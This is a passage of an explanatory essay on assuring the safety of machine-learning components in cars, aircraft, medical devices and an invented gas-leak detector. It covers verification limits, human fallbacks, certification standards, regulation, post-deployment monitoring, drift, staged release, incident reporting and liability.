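For images, defining what to prove is a bigger obstacle than size. A typical proof takes one photograph $x_0$ and shows that the model's label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the original label is wrong, the proof shows only that the model is consistently wrong near that photograph. When a pedestrian takes one step, thousands of pixels change by more than $\varepsilon$, and the proof no longer applies. To prove that a car will recognize every pedestrian, someone would have to define mathematically which images contain one, and the National Academies see no clear way to do this. Rain and fog are also hard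 to express as limits on pixel changes. Researchers could train another model to generate realistic weather and verify the first model on its output, but the proof would then depend on the generator being right.

The gas company is in a better position because its inputs are physical quantities. It could try to prove that its detector always raises the alarm above a certain concentration, whatever the humidity and sensor mode. A proof would rule out the sensor-mode shortcut for all such readings, which no finite test can do.

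### When stopping is not safe

A checker can prevent an accident only if the system has something safer to do. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs ran and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing. The pilots could still land without it. A gas plant can usually shut down, although doing so costs money.

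A safe state is often a matter of degree. When a car can't identify an object 100 meters ahead, the National Academies recommend slowing down and moving closer so that the camera gets a better view. The car has to start slowing early, because at 30 meters per second, with firm braking of 6 meters per second squared, it needs 75 meters to stop. If a checker first triggers the brakes 50 meters from an obstacle, the car still hits it at about 17 meters per second.

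In some situations no safe state exists. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so something must keep controlling it after a failure. A surgical robot that halts while closing an artery leaves the patient bleeding. Such systems need a backup that can continue the task, perhaps less well, from whatever situation the model has created. For an aircraft this may be a simpler controller that only keeps the wings level. The backup has to take over before the aircraft reaches a position from which it can't recover. Engineers also have to show that the backup works from the positions where it might take over, so they still face a large part of the original problem.

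### A person as the fallback

Designers often make a person the backup, but a good model leaves that person with almost nothing to do. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a clock-like pointer for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, missed clearly more of them after the first half hour.

People also miss more targets when the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. In the invented plants, about one in 5.8 million of the doubtful readings that the model passes to an operator will be a leak. If operators overlook 30 percent of those leaks, the combined system will miss 3.7 leaks in 1,000 instead of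 the intended one.

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to about 46 percent. A doctor who sees the model's answer first is therefore not an independent check on it. A hospital can have doctors record their own opinion beforehand, but then the model saves them no time.

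The Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 combined several of these weaknesses. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier movements and so failed to predict her path. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

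The operator was supposed to catch such errors but had been looking at a phone for much of the drive, and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators named this inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash. They also faulted Uber for not guarding against the complacency that automation produces. Months earlier, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

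The car already had a simpler safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while its own software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

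## Getting approval and watching the system in use

Suppose the gas company has trained its detector, tested it on the 200 recorded leaks and added a simple checker that can overrule it. Before the detector can be used to protect a plant, someone outside the project has to agree that the evidence is good enough. Most of the rules for that decision date from a time when engineers wrote all safety software by hand.

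### Why software standards fit learned components badly

Engineers who follow DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, trace each behavior from a written requirement to the code that produces it and the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests have run. If no test has run a line, either a test is missing or the program does something that no requirement covers.

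Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why tracing requirements and measuring test coverage fail for a neural network. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters. Every input also activates every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage, which takes real work with ordinary software. Full coverage is therefore worthless as evidence for a network. The network may also behave slightly differently in the aircraft, because developers train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small ones.

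The established car standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. It doesn't cover a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognize a pedestrian. A newer standard, ISO 21448, deals with such cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes its process from a draft of the standard. Engineers test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet those they haven't found. If the likelihood is too high, they change the design and start again. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

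Estimating unknown scenarios is the hardest part, for the same reason that a simulator can't show what its builders left out. Borg and colleagues note that such standards leave each company to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

### A safety case, step by step

Companies usually present that argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the invented gas-leak detector, they would look roughly like this:

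1. The engineers state what the plant needs from the detector, here at most one missed leak in 1,000. They can relax this figure if a separate checker also catches leaks. If they count on an operator to catch errors, they have to allow for operators who trust the machine too much.
2. They translate the requirement into properties of the model that they can measure, such as its miss rate in frost and with a worn sensor.
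3. They specify what the data must contain, for example leaks in every season, recorded with the sensors the plants use and labeled with the correct starting time. They then collect separate datasets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. They train several models, choose one and record the reasons for each decision.
5. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the verification data, which the developers have never seen. They may also prove some of its properties mathematically.
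6. The engineers install the model, test the whole system and monitor whether their assumptions still hold.

Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim, and the engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

Writing down data requirements can expose problems that don't show up in an accuracy score. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure in which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. They also cite a model for eye disease whose error rate fell by 30 percent when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

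### Where the argument usually breaks

The first weak point is translating a safety requirement into a measurable one. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, one of the requirements derived from "identify pedestrians" at a crossing is to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. But 0.93 doesn't follow from any tolerable number of deaths, so a safety case that uses it has to show how the two are connected.

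In another of their examples, a pedestrian detector is right in 80 percent of images, and the car relies on the majority of several images in a row. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If whatever hides the pedestrian in one image hides her in all five, the majority would be wrong 20 percent of the time. Those steps can hide this difference, so the argument needs evidence about how often the images share errors.

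Verification is the second weak point. AMLAS requires developers to justify that their test data are sufficient, but it doesn't set an amount. The gas company could complete all six stages and still have only 200 leaks to test on. Even if the detector caught all 200, the company could claim only that it misses at most about 15 leaks in 1,000. An honest safety case would state this and base any stronger claim on the checker, the physics and the limits on where the detector operates.

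Borg and colleagues tested how much work the method takes. They built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and brakes for pedestrians, and wrote what they believe is the first complete AMLAS safety case by people outside York. The case required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, although the system works only in very restricted conditions.

They also found that simulated training data are especially weak for negative examples (objects that are not pedestrians), presumably because a real street contains far more kinds of objects than anyone puts into a simulator. The formula for choosing among candidate models, which a project team can easily treat as a technical detail, also turned out to contain important safety tradeoffs, such as how many false alarms to accept for each extra pedestrian detected.

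SMIRK shows that a small team can carry out AMLAS, but not that AMLAS identifies safe systems, because nobody has driven a car with SMIRK and counted the accidents. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development and relying on manual work with few supporting tools. The manual work becomes a serious burden if a company updates its model every month.

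General-purpose AI models fit approval processes even less well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of these models' abilities only after training. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so assessors argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, though nobody may ever have shown that those were safe.

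### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The company and officials responsible had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that they had missed the danger largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

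Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with 27 versions of a program, sees this as a general weakness. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants them to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval process has this problem. An engineer who fills in a standard's checklist also wants to pass, and a checklist contains no reasoning for a critic to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter, clearer and focused on risk, rather than abolishing them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a stricter form, Assurance 2.0, which requires the people writing a case to record reasons why each claim might be false and answer them.

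These replies help, but the person who lists the doubts is often the one who wants approval. The case for approval would be more convincing if the gas company paid a separate team to look for leaks that the detector misses, and published how long the team searched and what it tried. If capable people with an incentive to find such leaks found none, that would be much stronger evidence than a list of doubts that the developers had answered to their own satisfaction.

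### How regulators handle the missing evidence

Aviation regulators have mostly kept machine learning out of functions where an error could be catastrophic. Engineers grade aircraft components by the consequences of failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B. It also wants developers to train models in advance on labeled examples.

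The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proceeded case by case, starting at level D. In the first case, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets existing rules, and the FAA documented the agreement for use in approvals. The network had to meet the same standard as conventional level D software.

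Both agencies are helping to write a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on what would be enough for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) still described the standard as a draft in October. The *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, the European standards group, gave a target of December 31, 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

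The agencies also disagree about what the standard should require. The FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. It wants measurements of the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad model. But for very rare failures, no practical measurement is enough, so assessors will also need evidence about the process.

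EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and on more advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

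EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. When the Act was adopted in 2024, these duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

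*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three safety specialists at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, argues that the Act's idea of risk comes from threats to social and human values and fits explosions and large spills poorly. The paper instead treats AI as part of a plant's safety barriers, the equipment and tasks that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. The invented detector would itself be a barrier because it shuts down the plant. A model that only predicts when a valve will wear out would affect a barrier without being one. Both need attention, but for the detector, engineers should check whether it can fail together with the other barriers.

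Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, took a similar position in May 2025, when it told the industry that the existing requirements for managing risks and barriers also apply to AI. This avoids waiting for new laws, but companies have to work out how rules written for valves and alarms apply to a trained model. Havtil has observed that companies often assess each AI system without considering how it will work with others, and rely on a person to step in when it fails.

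The American regulators for cars and medicine let products onto the market more easily than the aviation regulator, the FAA, does. The National Academies note that the FAA normally gets involved early in development, while the road safety agency, NHTSA, more often gets involved near the end. US car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices before sale, but a manufacturer can usually get clearance, often without a clinical trial, by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can also submit a plan listing the changes it intends to make to the model, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those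 changes without a new application.

### What monitoring has revealed

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that estimates every 15 minutes whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although outsiders had published few tests of it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its results for 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

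The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7 percent of sepsis cases.

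Epic replied that hospitals have to adjust the model before using it. In 2022 the company released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the original model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors began to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. It had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the models for collapsed lungs relied on drains.

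These results come from one hospital, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. It is more worrying that so many hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test. A hospital that only counted its alerts would have noticed the false alarms but not the 1,709 missed cases, because finding those takes a separate review of patients' records.

In a 2025 study, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or about 6 percent. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. This fits the idea that testing on patients finds faults earlier, though the two groups of devices may differ in other ways.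 The 6 percent is a lower limit on the share of devices with serious faults, because a device is recalled only after someone notices a fault.

Waymo's recall over school buses shows that a system with far fewer crashes than human drivers can still have a dangerous flaw. American drivers must stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, because children may cross the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times between the start of the school year and late 2025. The December recall was a software update to 3,067 cars.

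According to the district, five of the 19 incidents happened in November, after Waymo had said that an update fixed the problem. Nobody was hurt, so the flaw didn't show up in crash statistics. The district knew about it because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Waymo's own data contained the same events, but that data could reveal the flaw only if someone recognized the behavior as an error.

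### Drift

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it, which is called drift. New kinds of input may appear, such as readings from a different brand of sensor. The relationship between input and answer may also change, for instance when an old sensor shows a lower value for the same amount of gas. In 2022 Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from areas such as medicine and transport, and found that accuracy fell over time in 91 percent of cases.

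Counting failures reveals drift much too slowly when the events are rare. Suppose the hypothetical detector's miss rate rises from one leak in 1,000 to one in 100. With 20 leaks a year, the company would wait five years on average for the first miss, and it might dismiss that miss as bad luck.

The company can find out faster by releasing a little gas at each plant once a month. If the detector now misses one release in 100, it has an 87 percent chance of missing at least one of the 200 releases in the first month. If it still misses only one in 1,000, the chance is 18 percent, so a single miss is a reason to investigate and several would be a reason to stop. These tests detect an aging sensor well, but not a change that affects only large leaks.

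Hawkins and colleagues also recommend monitoring whether a model's inputs stay close to its training data. The gas company has 105 million readings a year, so it would notice even small changes quickly. But many changes in the readings are harmless, and some dangerous changes barely affect the readings, as in the winter sensor data from the Italian road.

A successful system can make its own accuracy harder to measure. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct alert then looks like a false alarm. If developers retrain the model on such records, it would learn not to flag similar patients.

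### Why each update weakens earlier evidence

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model, but Tan notes that statistical guarantees apply only to the tested configuration. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Suppose each yearly update of the gas-leak detector has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the company's checks don't catch. After ten updates, the chance of at least one such fault is about 18 percent.

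A company can reduce the risk of an update by running the old and new versions on the same readings. Most outputs will agree, so engineers can concentrate on the disagreements. If the new version misses any of the 200 recorded leaks that the old one caught, they can reject it immediately. If it catches all of them, the company still knows little about how it will perform on leaks unlike those 200.

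The FDA's approach of approving a plan for changes in advance works best when each new version can be tested thoroughly. The maker of an X-ray model can check every version on thousands of fresh images. The gas company couldn't test every version as thoroughly, even if it promised to, because it wouldn't have enough leaks to test on.

Lee and colleagues point out that a product built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model, sometimes without notice. Nobody can then say which version the safety case describes. For a safety-critical use, the operator should at least have a contract that keeps the tested version available.

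### Releasing a system before anyone can show it is safe

For the strictest safety targets, evidence gathered before release will never be enough. Regulators must therefore either keep the system out of use or let people use it while the evidence is incomplete.

The best argument for early release is that waiting can also lead to deaths. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the study on how far self-driving cars must drive, made this case with David Groves in 2017. They modeled what would happen if the United States allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

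The calculation assumes that someone knows the cars are 10 percent safer, but no company can drive enough miles to show that before mass use. So a regulator has to decide whether to release cars that are probably somewhat safer but might be more dangerous.

The opposing argument is that this risk can fall on people who have not agreed to it. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who agrees to take part and can leave, the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe had not consented to the test. The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of having investigators look for the causes after accidents. They also suggest that review boards, like those that approve experiments on people, examine a company's plans before a trial and again as it develops.

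Supporters of early release can answer that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, including learners and drunk ones. That is a fair point if the new cars are at least as safe, but nobody yet knows whether they are. A review board can't obtain consent from everyone on the road, but it can require the company to limit the danger, stop at an agreed point and compensate people it injures.

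The usual compromise is staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few cars or plants, watches closely and expands if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the gas company replaces its old detectors with a new one that, unknown to anyone, misses one leak in ten. On average the first miss comes with the tenth leak, whether the company starts with ten plants or all 200. Starting small therefore reduces the expected harm only after this first warning. If the company needs six months to find and fix the fault and keeps using the detector meanwhile, it would miss another 0.05 leaks on average with ten plants and one with 200.

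Staging can be slow. The ten plants have only one leak a year between them, so that first warning would take ten years. Staging works well for faults that appear often, such as false alarms or confusion at a particular junction, but poorly for rare disasters.

Some systems can collect evidence without exposing anyone to extra danger. Hawkins and colleagues describe shadow deployment, in which a new system runs in real conditions while the existing one stays in control. The gas company could keep its old detector, run the new one beside it and compare the two after every leak. If the company also let the new detector order shutdowns, the plants would be safer from the first day, as long as they could tolerate the extra false alarms.

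Early release is therefore easiest to defend where the present alternative kills many people and each failure harms only a few. Road traffic meets both conditions, but a chemical plant usually meets neither, since serious accidents there are rare and one can kill hundreds. The plant can also keep its old detector running, so a company that wants to remove it early needs a better reason than the value of the data.

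### How reporting, audits and liability change incentives

Limits on a trial protect people only if the company reports what goes wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, which was a serious setback. The company later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000, which were small for its size. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

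The National Academies propose that companies notify an independent, publicly funded body of crashes and near misses caused by a system misreading its surroundings. That body would investigate the causes and publish the results, which could help other companies prevent the same accidents. Companies would also have to fix the faults in systems already in use.

A reporting rule needs a definition of an incident, which Norway's petroleum industry still lacks for AI. If the gas company reported only injuries, it might have nothing to report for decades. It would learn much more by reporting every leak that a person found before the detector did, and every case in which the checker overruled the detector. But a company that searches harder finds more incidents, so it appears less safe than one that doesn't search. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing how each company searches for incidents,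 and by punishing concealed incidents far more severely than reported ones.

Audits can reveal problems that companies miss or don't disclose. The National Academies recommend that auditors periodically reassess systems in use, in addition to automatic monitoring. An auditor with access to hospital records could have found the cases the sepsis model missed without waiting for a university to study it. It matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because one who relies on the company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient.

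Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent accidents that no rule anticipated. It works poorly for disasters that cost more than the company owns. Suppose a company worth $200 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would cause $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company can lose at most $200 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. A safeguard that prevents the leak for $500,000 a year is worth buying for society but not for the company. Compulsory insurance for the full damage would correct this if an insurer could estimate the risk, but the insurer would have to estimate it from the same 200 leaks.

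Opaque models make it harder for injured people to win in court, because they may have to show what was wrong with the product. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They also let a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that one is likely. A manufacturer with good test records and incident reports will find it easier to rebut the presumption.
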